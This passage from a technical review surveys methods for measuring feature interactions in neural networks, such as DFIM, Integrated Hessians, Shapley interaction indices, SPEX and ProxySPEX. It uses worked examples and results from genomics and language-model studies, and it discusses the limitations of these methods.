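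Other results from the study give little support to the interactions. The networks had an AUC of 0.63, no better than logistic regression on two existing genetic scores and the same clinical data. When Isgut and colleagues multiplied the top two variants together and tested the product, they found no interaction. They suggest that the interaction may take a more complicated form or involve further features. A simpler explanation is that both variants had large weights because of their separate effects, and these weights produced a high interaction score wherever the two variants shared a unit. Separate networks for single features might have reduced this problem, but the researchers do not describe any.

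Isgut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 248 pairs may be false and that a score doesn't show the direction of an interaction. A stricter test would be to train the same networks on outcomes simulated from a purely additive model, then check which of the real scores exceed the scores obtained without any interaction.

### Images, DNA and text

The inputs to the breast-cancer networks, such as age, had fixed meanings. In a network for photographs, a first-layer weight belongs to a pixel or a position within a filter. A filter three pixels wide connects only neighbouring pixels, so a pixel in a dog's eye and one in its ear share no first-layer unit and score zero, even if later layers combine them. What a pixel shows also changes when the dog moves, so Liu, Wang and colleagues call a search for interactions over a whole image dataset meaningless. They adapted PID to score one image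 at a time. In an experiment they describe as exploratory, the highest scores for a picture of an ankle boot traced its outline. A ReLU network is normally linear near any one image, so these scores show which pixels connect strongly to the same active units, but they don't measure a joint effect.

In one-hot encoded DNA, two letters can never both be present at the same position, so computing their mixed difference would require an input that doesn't represent a sequence. A fully connected network still has weights for both letters, and NID gives the pair a score.

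Language models differ even more from the networks NID was designed for. Their first weights act on the numbers in a token's embedding, which usually have no individual meaning, and the same weights apply wherever the token occurs. A step called attention then combines information from different tokens, using connection strengths that the model computes separately for each text. The stored weights alone therefore don't determine which words interact, so an experimenter has to look for interactions by changing the text and measuring the output.

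## Measuring pairwise interactions at one input

For DNA, the most direct way to find interactions by changing the input is pairwise in silico (computer-simulated) mutagenesis. This method changes two letters of a sequence, separately and together, and runs the network on the original and the three mutated versions. If the original letters count as present and their replacements as absent, the four outputs give the mixed difference for that pair in that sequence.

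### The cost of double mutation

*Predicting higher-order mutational effects in an RNA enzyme by machine learning* uses measurements of every single and double mutant of the CPEB3 ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself. The molecule folds by pairing letters, such as G with C. Mutations that broke a pair usually left little activity, but a second mutation that restored the pairing brought the activity back. If, for example, 80 per cent of the original molecules cut themselves, 10 per cent of each single mutant and 80 per cent of the double mutant, the mixed difference is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.4. Single mutations alone would show that both letters matter, but not that they pair with each other.

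The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the sequence length. The ribozyme had 207 single mutants but 21,114 double mutants. A sequence of 200 letters has 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 pairs of positions. With one replacement letter per position, measuring every pair takes 20,101 evaluations of the network, counting the original and the single mutants. With all three possible replacements, each pair has nine double mutants, and the total rises to 179,701 evaluations.

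Laboratory experiments can test fewer pairs. *Multi-scale dissection, compaction and derivatization of mammalian developmental enhancers* notes that a 300-letter DNA sequence has more than 400,000 double mutants, too many for its collection of test sequences. The researchers therefore pooled mutations that disrupt the same binding site and measured interactions between sites instead of between letters.

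Testing every pair of positions is feasible when the sequence is short. In *Interpreting the CTCF-mediated sequence grammar of genome folding with AkitaV2*, Smaruj, Kamulegeya and colleagues (2025) mutated pairs of positions in 100 strong binding sites for the protein CTCF and used a network that predicts how DNA folds to estimate the effects. Each site, including 15 letters on either side, had 49 positions and therefore 1,176 pairs. Each of CTCF's zinc fingers probably recognises three neighbouring letters, so the researchers expected mutations within the same triplet to interact. They found no such pattern, and the effects of weak mutations were additive. However, they averaged the effects over all 100 sites, which would hide an interaction whose sign varied between sites.

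### Deep Feature Interaction Maps

*Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), which avoid running the network on every double mutant. DFIM uses importance scores, such as DeepLIFT scores or gradients, because one backward pass scores every letter at once.

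1. Compute the importance of every letter in the original sequence.
2. Choose a source position and change its letter.
3. Compute the importance of every letter again.
4. Subtract the new scores from the old ones. The result at each target position is that target's Feature Interaction Score with the source.
5. Repeat with the other two replacement letters and keep the largest score for each target.
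6. Repeat for every source position and arrange the scores in a table.

If a target's importance were exactly the output with the target minus the output without it, the change in step 4 would be the mixed difference. DFIM instead estimates each target's importance. One backward pass gives the estimates for all targets, so DFIM needs one pass for the original sequence and one for each source mutation. For 200 positions, that is 201 passes with one replacement per position, or 601 with all three.

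The estimate can differ from the mixed difference and can depend on which feature is the source. The table shows this for an AND function, max(0, 2a + 3b − 4), and an OR function, 1 − max(0, 1 − 2a − 2b). Both features are present at the start, and DeepLIFT uses a reference input in which both are absent.

| Function | Mixed difference | Gradient: target a, target b | DeepLIFT: target a, target b |
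|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 2, 3 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| OR | −1 | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

For AND, removing either feature switches the hidden unit off, so the other feature's gradient falls from a nonzero value to zero. For OR, the output is the same whether one feature is present or both, so the gradients are zero in each case and do not reveal the interaction. DeepLIFT detects it because it compares the input with a reference instead of measuring only the local slope.

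The method can also treat a whole motif as one feature. It adds up the importance of the letters in the target motif and disrupts the source motif by replacing each letter with a mixture of all four. For DNA with a combined G and C content of 46 per cent, the mixture is 0.27 A, 0.23 C, 0.23 G and 0.27 T.

### Motifs, flanking letters and genetic variants

Greenside and colleagues first tested DFIM on 60,000 random sequences of 200 letters. A third contained the motif of the transcription factor ELF1, a third contained that of SIX5, and a third contained both. The network was trained to identify the sequences with both motifs, and it did so perfectly on held-out data. Motifs for AP1 and TAL1 were also inserted at random, but they did not affect the correct label. DFIM gave high scores only to ELF1–SIX5 pairs, whether it used DeepLIFT or gradients.

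This rule is an AND, which DeepResolve, the method that uses ascent on hidden channels, classifies as additive, so DFIM can find interactions that DeepResolve is not designed to report. But AP1 and TAL1 were easy controls, because motifs with no effect on the output should have low importance however the rest of the sequence changes. A harder test would include two motifs that each raise the output without interacting.

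The next network predicted where GATA1, GATA2 and TAL1 bind in a human blood cell line, with an AUC of 0.953. GATA1 and TAL1 are known to bind together. Greenside and colleagues disrupted GATA1 motifs, measured how the importance of TAL1 motifs in the same sequence changed, and grouped the motif pairs by the distance between them.

| Distance (letters) | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 13,004 |
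| 20–50 | 18,898 |
| 50–100 | 28,684 |
| 100–200 | 211,154 |

Pairs under 20 letters apart had significantly higher scores than each of the other groups (p < 10⁻¹⁶). With so many pairs, even a small difference would be significant, so the p-value is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Some pairs about 70 letters apart also had strong scores. In support of these, a separate study of genetic variants found that mutations in GATA1 motifs affected TAL1 binding up to 75 letters away. Disrupting TAL1 motifs instead gave a similar distribution of scores, so the possible asymmetry mattered little here.

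The third test concerned Cbf1, a yeast protein that binds the DNA letters CACGTG. The network predicted how strongly Cbf1 binds from the five letters on either side of this core. Averaged over the 5,000 strongest-binding sequences, DFIM found a strong interaction between a T just before the core and an A just after it. Earlier researchers had found the same interaction by fitting a linear model, with terms for letters and pairs of letters, to the network's predictions. DFIM also found an interaction they had not, between the same T and a T two places after the core. Among the 5,000 weakest-binding sequences, all the interaction scores were low.

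With ten variable positions, each sequence has only 405 double mutants, so Greenside and colleagues could have computed the exact mixed differences and compared them with DFIM's scores to see how good the approximation is. The training data covered over a million combinations of flanking letters, nearly all the possible ones, so unfamiliar mutants would have been a minor concern.

Greenside and colleagues studied single-letter DNA differences between people that change how strongly a protein binds. They used a network trained to predict which DNA is accessible in blood cells. For one variant in a motif for the protein JUND, changing A to G removed the importance of the entire motif, and binding was weaker with G in laboratory data. For all five proteins tested, variants known to affect binding had higher interaction scores with nearby letters than control variants.

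This suggests that DFIM could help identify the variants that matter, as Greenside and colleagues propose. But the controls were variants with the least evidence of affecting binding. Ordinary single mutations might have separated the two groups just as well, so the comparison does not show that interaction scores add information. DFIM's clearer advantage is that it shows which neighbouring motif a variant disrupts, even when the variant lies just outside it.

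### Significance against shuffled sequences

To decide which scores are high enough to count as interactions, Greenside and colleagues shuffle each sequence while preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. They score the shuffled sequences and fit a normal distribution to those scores. An original score is significant if its p-value under this distribution is below 0.05 after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, about 1,990 of the 39,800 ordered pairs in a 200-letter sequence would pass by chance.

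In the simulation, most ELF1–SIX5 pairs passed this test and no other kind of pair did. However, shuffling destroys most motifs, so the test compares each pair with letters that mostly have little effect. Two motifs with strong effects could therefore pass because of small errors in their importance scores. Passing shows that a pair's score is high compared with scores in random DNA, but not that it is high for two working motifs.

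Ullah and Ben-Hur (2021), in *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features*, use a closer comparison for some of their data. They shuffle the sequences, then insert learned motifs at random positions, so the background contains working motifs but not their natural arrangement.

They also computed DFIM's scores with another importance method and compared them with interactions taken from a network's attention layer. Of DFIM's top 15 interactions, the attention method also found 12 in the GATA1–TAL1 data, 14 in human promoters and all 15 in the plant *Arabidopsis*. DFIM took 8 to 20 times as long. Ullah and Ben-Hur consider the shared interactions promising candidates for laboratory work. But both methods analyse the same trained network, so both could detect a pattern that the network has learned wrongly.

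Two newer methods are also designed to distinguish interactions from the individual effects of features. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) argues that existing interaction scores mix the two. Its method, Diamond, removes the individual effects before choosing a threshold that limits the expected share of false discoveries. *BaGGLS* (2025) fits a regression to motif importance scores from many sequences. In synthetic DNA containing the two-part motif of the protein REST, it ranked the interaction between the parts above their individual effects.

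### Integrated Hessians

DFIM suits inputs with a few possible values, such as DNA letters. For continuous inputs, the natural counterpart of the mixed difference is the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measures how the slope for one feature changes as another feature changes. The Hessian is the table of these derivatives for all pairs. Like the gradient, it describes the function only very close to one input. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, trained an XOR network whose output was flat around all four inputs, so its Hessian there was zero even though the two features interact strongly.

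Their method, Integrated Hessians, avoids this by following a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which defines the importance of feature i as

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

These importance scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Since φᵢ is also a function of the input, Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to it again, which divides the importance of feature i among all the features. For two different features i and j, the result is

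Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

The self term Γᵢᵢ has the same form plus a term containing the first derivative. All the terms add up to f(x) − f(x′), counting Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ separately.

For example, take f = ab at (1,1) with the baseline (0,0). The slope with respect to a is b, which equals αb along the line, so the importance of a is a∫αb dα = ab/2. Dividing ab/2 between the two features in the same way gives 1/4 to each. The importance of b divides equally too:

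| | Share due to a | Share due to b |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of a | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Importance of b | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The four terms add up to 1, which is the change in output. The mixed difference is also 1, but the two cross terms add up to only 1/2. Janizek and colleagues interpret a self term as the feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions. This interpretation gives each feature a main effect of 1/4, although neither raises the output without the other. The size of a cross term depends on the rule used to divide up the change in output, so it does not measure the mixed difference.

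Integrated Hessians gives information that importance scores omit. For XOR written as a + b − 2ab, Integrated Gradients gives both features an importance of 0 at (0,0), where they are absent, and at (1,1), where their effects cancel. Integrated Hessians distinguishes these cases because its terms are all 0 at (0,0), while at (1,1) the self terms are 1/2 and the cross terms are −1/2.

### Smoothing a ReLU network

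A ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at sharp bends. Its second derivatives are zero on every piece and undefined at the bends, so a program that computes them returns zero for every interaction. For AND written as max(0, a + b − 1), leaving out the bend makes both cross terms zero, and the self terms add up to 0.31 instead of 1.

After training, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which rounds off ReLU's bend, and keep the weights the same. As β increases, SoftPlus approaches ReLU, and for this AND function the cross terms approach 0.17 each and the self terms 0.33. The product ab gave 0.25 for every term, although the two functions have the same output whenever each feature is 0 or 1. The terms therefore depend on the function's output at points between the inputs that actually occur, as DeepResolve's labels do.

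A large β keeps the network close to the original but makes the second derivative a narrow spike, which a program may miss if it samples few points along the line. For a single unit with d features, Janizek and colleagues derive an upper limit on the number of points needed that is proportional to dβ². They typically needed fewer than 300 points and often about 50. If the terms don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), the program needs more points. Comparing the network's predictions before and after smoothing would show whether β is too small.

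They tested the method on two synthetic datasets with five features. In one, the output was a weighted sum of products of features, and in the other it was a weighted sum of minima and maxima of features. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the pairs' true contributions, either for individual inputs or with their magnitudes averaged over all inputs. The Shapley interaction index, covered in the next section, measures a pair's joint effect with different sets of other features present.

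| Method | Products, individual | Products, averaged | Min/max, individual | Min/max, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 | 1.000 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 | 1.000 |
| Hessian at the input | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 | 1.000 |

All three methods ranked the pairs perfectly after averaging, so a good overall ranking doesn't guarantee a good explanation of one input. The low values for minima and maxima may partly reflect how the test defined a pair's "true contribution". It used the whole term, such as 10 × max(x₁, x₂), which also contains separate effects of x₁ and x₂, so an accurate interaction score would not have to match it.

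### Dependence on the baseline

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every method that divides a prediction among features compares it with some reference, whether or not the user chooses one. Common references include all zeros, the average of the data and random training examples. The function ab at (1,1) shows how much the choice matters for Integrated Hessians:

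| Baseline | Self term for a | Self term for b | Each cross term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With (0,1) as the baseline, b never changes, so the method assigns the whole output to a. The calculation is correct in every row, but each row compares the input with a different baseline. If a word or a DNA letter is the same in the input and the baseline, all its interactions are zero.

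When there is no natural baseline, Janizek and colleagues suggest averaging over baselines from the training data, a version they call Expected Hessians. Greenside and colleagues mostly used shuffled copies of the input as DeepLIFT's references. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary reference, though it still depends on the collection the references come from.

Importance methods also give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. DFIM subtracts one set of importance scores from another, so its results also depend on which importance method is used. Greenside and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several importance methods.

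### Unrealistic mutants

A mutated sequence may be unlike anything in the training data, and we may then learn little about the original from the network's response. Smaruj and colleagues compared two ways of disrupting a CTCF site in eight versions of their network. Replacing the site's letters with zeros, which represent no letter, had inconsistent effects across the eight versions, while randomly shuffling the letters had consistent effects. The mixture of letters that DFIM substitutes for a disrupted motif is also not a DNA sequence, and neither is any point on the straight line between an all-zero baseline and a one-hot sequence.

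Gradients add to the problem. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that gradients for DNA include directions that lead away from real sequences, which appear as noise in the importance scores. A network that predicts accurately can also have a rough output surface, where the gradient changes sharply between similar sequences, and DFIM would report such a change as an interaction.

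Mutating one real letter to another has a different risk, because it can create a new motif. Suppose a sequence contains GATC, and changing the C to A creates GATA, a motif the network recognises. The importance of the neighbouring letters may then change considerably, even though the original C did not interact with them. DFIM takes the largest score over the three possible replacements, which makes it more likely to report this change as an interaction.

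To reduce the influence of accidental motifs in any one background, Nagai and colleagues describe inserting the motifs, singly and together, into many random sequences and averaging the results. Smaruj and colleagues found that inserted CTCF sites had nearly the same effects across ten shuffled backgrounds, with correlations above 0.99. However, averaging measures how two motifs interact in random DNA rather than in a particular sequence.

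### Saturation

If one mutation has already removed most of a sequence's activity, a further mutation can remove little more. Smaruj and colleagues observed this in their CTCF sites, where the combined effect of strong mutations was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that a strong mutation stops CTCF from binding at all. This saturation produces a non-zero mixed difference between almost any two strong mutations, whether or not the letters interact specifically with each other.

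The enhancer study in mammals avoids part of this problem by comparing each double disruption with a multiplicative expectation. For example, if disrupting one binding site leaves 50 per cent of the activity and disrupting another leaves 40 per cent, disrupting both should leave 20 per cent. Adding the two losses would predict −10 per cent, which is impossible. A multiplicative expectation is the same as additivity on a logarithmic scale, so whether two sites appear to interact again depends on the output scale.

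Saturation also occurs in language models. Janizek and colleagues applied Integrated Hessians to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. The model's confidence that "a bad movie" was negative was 99.81 per cent, and it rose only to 99.84 per cent when they added "terrible", "awful" and "horrible". Nearly the same total is now divided among four adjectives instead of one, so each contributes less. This produces positive interactions between the negative adjectives, which a reader could mistake for a sign that they make the review more favourable. In "this movie was not bad", by contrast, the positive interaction between "not" and "bad" reflects negation.

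Using the logit does not always remove saturation. *Evolutionary Constraints Improve Protein Large Language Model Predictions for Protein Stability* examined double mutations in the protein p53 with the network D2Deep. Even before the final S-shaped function is applied, the score for two mutations was consistently lower than the sum of their separate scores, including for control pairs not thought to interact. The study therefore measured each pair against the trend among the controls.

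Suppose two mutations score 5 each and control pairs typically reach 80 per cent of the sum of their individual scores. A double mutant that scores 9 is 1 below the additive prediction of 10 but 1 above the control trend of 8, so the interaction is negative by the first standard and positive by the second. Of 12 double mutants that earlier work had validated as interacting, 10 scored higher relative to the trend than controls the same distance apart (p = 0.002). These controls contain working positions with measurable effects, so they are a stricter comparison than shuffled sequences, but choosing them requires some prior knowledge of which pairs do not interact.

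## Finding interactions among hundreds of features

Double mutation scores a pair of features in one context, but the score can change with the other features present. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the following scores when some of the three main words are masked, with positive scores meaning praise:

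| Other words kept | "fails" masked | "fails" kept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −2 |
| "never" | −1 | 1 |
| "impress" | 2 | −2 |
| "never" and "impress" | −2 | 4 |

The mixed difference of "never" and "impress" is −2 + 1 − 2 + 0 = −3 when "fails" is masked, because "never" turns the praise into criticism. It is 4 − 1 + 2 − 2 = 3 when "fails" is kept.

### Averaging over contexts

The Shapley interaction index averages the mixed difference over every possible context:

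I(i,j) = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] Δ_ij(T).

Here n is the number of features, T is any subset of the features other than i and j, and |T| is its size. Δ_ij(T) is the mixed difference of i and j when the features in T are present and the others are absent. Each subset size from 0 to n − 2 gets the same total weight, 1/(n − 1), split equally among the subsets of that size.

With three features, the third is either absent or present, and each case has a weight of one half. The index is (4 + 10)/2 = 7 for "never" and "fails", and (−2 + 4)/2 = 1 for "fails" and "impress". For "never" and "impress" it is (−3 + 3)/2 = 0, because two strong interactions cancel.

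The index extends the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the effect of adding a single feature over contexts. The Shapley values here are 1.5 for "never", 1 for "fails" and 1.5 for "impress". All three are positive, although "never" and "fails" each lower the score on their own. The values add up to 4, the score of the whole phrase. Adding the three pair scores would bring the total to 12, so the pair scores are not shares of the output.

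Shapley–Taylor scores are designed to add up to the change in output. If the index covers only single words and pairs, each word's score is its effect with no other word present. Each pair's score is its mixed difference with no other word present, plus a share of any higher-order interaction. In the example, adding the third word raises every pair's mixed difference by 6, and the index divides this 6 equally among the three pairs.

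The Faithful Shapley index instead chooses scores that best predict the output for every subset. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, write it as a weighted least-squares problem:

minimise Σ_T w_T [v(T) − Σ_(S⊆T, |S|≤2) I_S]².

Here v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present, I_S is the score of a single feature or pair, and w_T is a weight that depends on the size of T. The weights force an exact fit when all or none of the features are present.

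| | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Faithful Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | – | −1 | −2 |
| "fails" | – | −2 | −3 |
| "impress" | – | 2 | 1 |
| "never" and "fails" | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| "never" and "impress" | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "fails" and "impress" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Predictions made by adding up the Shapley–Taylor scores are exact for the single words but off by 2 for each two-word phrase. With the Faithful Shapley scores, the predictions are off by 1 for all six words and phrases, which halves the total squared error. The two Shapley indices in the outer columns agree on pairs here but generally differ when there are more features.

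### The cost of exact scores

Testing all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features in one context takes about half a million evaluations, which is feasible for a small network. But the exact interaction indices use the network's outputs for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) subsets of the features. Scores computed from the network's weights avoid these evaluations but don't suit language models.

Kim and Lee reduced a different part of the computation. The formula for the Faithful Shapley index corrects each set's score using larger sets. The weight of each correction depends only on the sizes of the two sets, so their program can go through the features one at a time and keep two running counts instead of comparing every pair of sets. They represent the calculation as a tensor train, a chain of small tables whose product gives a very large one.

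The program took 0.025 seconds to compute interactions of up to three features among 14, compared with 2 seconds for the exact mode of SHAP-IQ, an existing package. With 20 features it took 8 seconds, while SHAP-IQ ran out of memory. However, the program needs the model's output for every subset of features as its input. Each output here was an average over 100 background examples, so 20 features required about 105 million model evaluations. The 8 seconds apparently exclude the time for these evaluations. Kim and Lee put the practical limit at about 25 features.

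*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) avoids listing the subsets by fitting a simpler function to the model near the chosen input. This surrogate is multilinear, meaning it is a sum of products of transformed features. Multiplying every feature outside a pair by t makes the surrogate's output a polynomial in t, and the coefficient of each power combines the contributions of all subsets of the other features that have the same size. The Shapley weights depend only on subset size, so a few values of t are enough to compute the interaction. For one pair among 10 features, this takes 36 evaluations of the surrogate instead of 1,024.

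The result is exact for the surrogate but not for the original model. If the surrogate's error on any subset is at most ε, the error in a pair's score is at most 4ε. On diabetes data with 10 features, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact scores was 0.99 for single features, 0.64 for pairs and 0.14 for triples. On inputs with 50 and 100 features, Heidari and colleagues measured how well the method found important single features, not interactions.

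### SPEX

Kang and colleagues assume that only a few interactions matter and look for those directly. They treat the output as a function of the mask m, a list with a 1 for each feature kept and a 0 for each feature masked, and write it as a sum over all sets of features:

f(m) = Σ_S F(S) (−1)^(number of features in S that m keeps).

The numbers F(S) are Fourier coefficients. For a pair of features, F(S) is one quarter of the mixed difference, averaged over all contexts with equal weight. For "never" and "fails", F(S) is 7/4. Larger sets also have coefficients, so the same search can find interactions among three or more features.

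SPEX finds the large coefficients as follows:

1. Run the model on 256 masks, chosen so that a Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 sums. Each sum adds up the coefficients of a different group of feature sets.
2. Flip the same selection of features in all 256 masks, so that kept features become masked and vice versa, and run the model again. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains an odd number of flipped features.
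3. Repeat with other selections. If a group contains only one large coefficient, the pattern of sign changes identifies its set.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other sums, which may leave a single large coefficient in a group that had two.

Three different groupings, each with its own 256 masks, provide more chances to separate the coefficients.

Suppose the only large coefficient in a group is 0.8 and belongs to words 2 and 5. Flipping only one of these words changes the sum to about −0.8, while flipping both or neither leaves it at about 0.8. With 1,000 words, flipping one at a time would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead flips many words at once, in patterns taken from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used in digital communications. This takes 55 repetitions in addition to the original masks, or 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls in total.

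Small coefficients in the same group can make some of the signs wrong. The basic decoder still identifies the set if the wrong signs and the features in the set total at most five. It can therefore correct up to three wrong signs for a pair of features but none for a set of five. SPEX also uses how certain each sign is, which lets it correct more errors.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on two models. One was a version of DistilBERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and the other was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, tested on questions about texts from HotpotQA and DROP. The features were words, except for HotpotQA, where they were whole sentences. They measured faithfulness by R², the share of the variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts across 10,000 new random masks. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting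 the average.

The table compares SPEX with LIME, SHAP and Faith-Banzhaf. LIME fits a linear function, SHAP estimates Shapley values, and Faith-Banzhaf fits every interaction up to a chosen size. The Faith-Banzhaf column gives the pairwise version.

| Data and number of features | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | not feasible |
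| DROP, 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | not feasible |

In every row, SPEX predicted better than the methods without interactions. Pairwise Faith-Banzhaf was about as good wherever it could run, so the main advantage of SPEX is that it works on long inputs. Shapley values divide up the output for the full text and aren't designed to predict masked texts, so SHAP's negative scores don't mean that its values are wrong. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, the pairwise Faithful Shapley index scored 0.82 and the Shapley–Taylor index scored −0.30, which is consistent with their different aims.

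HotpotQA also marks the sentences a person needs to answer each question. The ten strongest interactions from SPEX contained a higher proportion of marked sentences than the ten strongest from Faith-Banzhaf or Faithful Shapley. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three marked sentences.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of calls to a large model take a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by assuming that interactions form a hierarchy, in which a set with a large coefficient usually contains smaller sets that also have large coefficients. To test this, they listed the sets with the strongest coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller set was also on the list. For example, if the list contains the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the first three sets each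 score 1. The last scores 1/2, because {1} is on the list but {3} is not, so the average is 7/8.

The average was consistently above 80 per cent on 20 examples from each of two tasks, sentiment classification and matching images to captions. Both tasks used fairly small models, DistilBERT and CLIP, so this is weaker evidence about the larger Llama models that the method was also applied to.

ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees added one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, keeps the largest ones and optionally re-estimates them from the model's original outputs. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy.

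Reading the coefficients from a tree is exact. Start with the leaves and combine the two branches at each split: half their sum gives the coefficients without the splitting feature, and half their difference gives those with it. For example, suppose a tree outputs 4 if words a and b are both kept and 0 otherwise. At the split on b, the branches are 0 and 4, which gives a constant of 2 and a coefficient of −2 for {b}. The split on a combines these with a branch that is always 0:

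| Set | Masked branch | Kept branch | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 2 | (0 + 2)/2 = 1 |
| {b} | 0 | −2 | (0 − 2)/2 = −1 |
| {a} | – | – | (0 − 2)/2 = −1 |
| {a, b} | – | – | (0 + 2)/2 = 1 |

The mixed difference is 4, which is four times the last coefficient. The example also shows why hierarchies may be common, since an AND produces coefficients for all subsets of its inputs.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the same three kinds of text, now with 256 to 512 words or 64 to 128 sentences, and on image–caption pairs with 60 to 85 image patches and words. The baselines were SPEX and LASSO, a linear fit that sets many weights to zero. On average, ProxySPEX was roughly 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than LASSO. LASSO's scores soon stopped improving as the number of masks grew.

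For the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth as many model calls. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a successor that calculates the chosen index directly from the trees, without the Fourier coefficients. This can be much faster.

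The features can also be parts of the network. Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three layers of a Llama model as features and measured its accuracy on history questions with 5,000 random subsets of heads. The model was more accurate on new questions when they used these results to choose which heads to remove than when they used LASSO or the best of the random subsets. Interactions also accounted for a larger share of the variation in later layers. The test had only 111 questions, so each one changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point.

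### When there are many interactions

SPEX works only if most groups contain at most one large coefficient. In the longest reviews, it found an average of 82 large coefficients. If 82 coefficients fall into 256 groups at random, each has a 73 per cent chance of being alone in its group. With three groupings, 98 per cent are alone at least once. With 1,000 large coefficients and the same three groupings, only about 6 per cent would be. SPEX could then subtract only a few, and most of the others would remain mixed together. More masks per group would help but would require more model calls.

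The minute fraction of non-zero coefficients that Kang and colleagues report in their explanations is weak evidence of sparsity. An input with 1,024 features has about 10³⁰⁸ possible coefficients, so any list short enough to store would contain only a minute fraction of them. The R² is more informative. For the longest reviews it was 0.71, so the 82 coefficients missed almost a third of the variation, which could have come from many small effects, for example. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that interactions in language models are highly sparse, but notes that extracting them takes exponential time in the worst case.

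Whether a function is sparse also depends on how we write it. An AND of ten features is a single term if each term represents a set of features all being present, but it has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form because it keeps noise in the outputs small. In the other form, the coefficient for ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 separate outputs, so their errors accumulate.

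### When the smaller sets don't matter

XOR violates ProxySPEX's assumption. If the output is 4 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise, the pair has a coefficient of −2, but each word's own coefficient is 0. A decision tree chooses one split at a time, and splitting on either word leaves an average output of 2 on both sides. The first split therefore doesn't improve the prediction, even though splitting next on the other word would make it perfect. Among 400 words, a first split determined by noise would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of landing on one of the two.

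Butler and colleagues confirmed the problem with a function made from ten random sets of five features, without their subsets. Boosted trees performed poorly on it. SPEX doesn't have this weakness, because its sign patterns identify a set whether or not its subsets have large coefficients. An experimenter can detect this kind of failure by testing the trees on new masks, where they would have a low R². Butler and colleagues warn that when R² is low, the interactions may misrepresent the model.

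### What random masks leave out

An explanation can get a high R² on new masks without describing how the model responds to normal text. For 1,000 features, 95 per cent of random masks keep between about 469 and 531 of them, so SPEX and ProxySPEX mostly measure how the model responds to text with about half its words missing. Few models were trained on such text. A classifier might respond to the masking symbol itself, or rely on isolated words because the sentences are no longer intact. The test masks remove just as many words, so an explanation that predicts these responses well could still get a high R².

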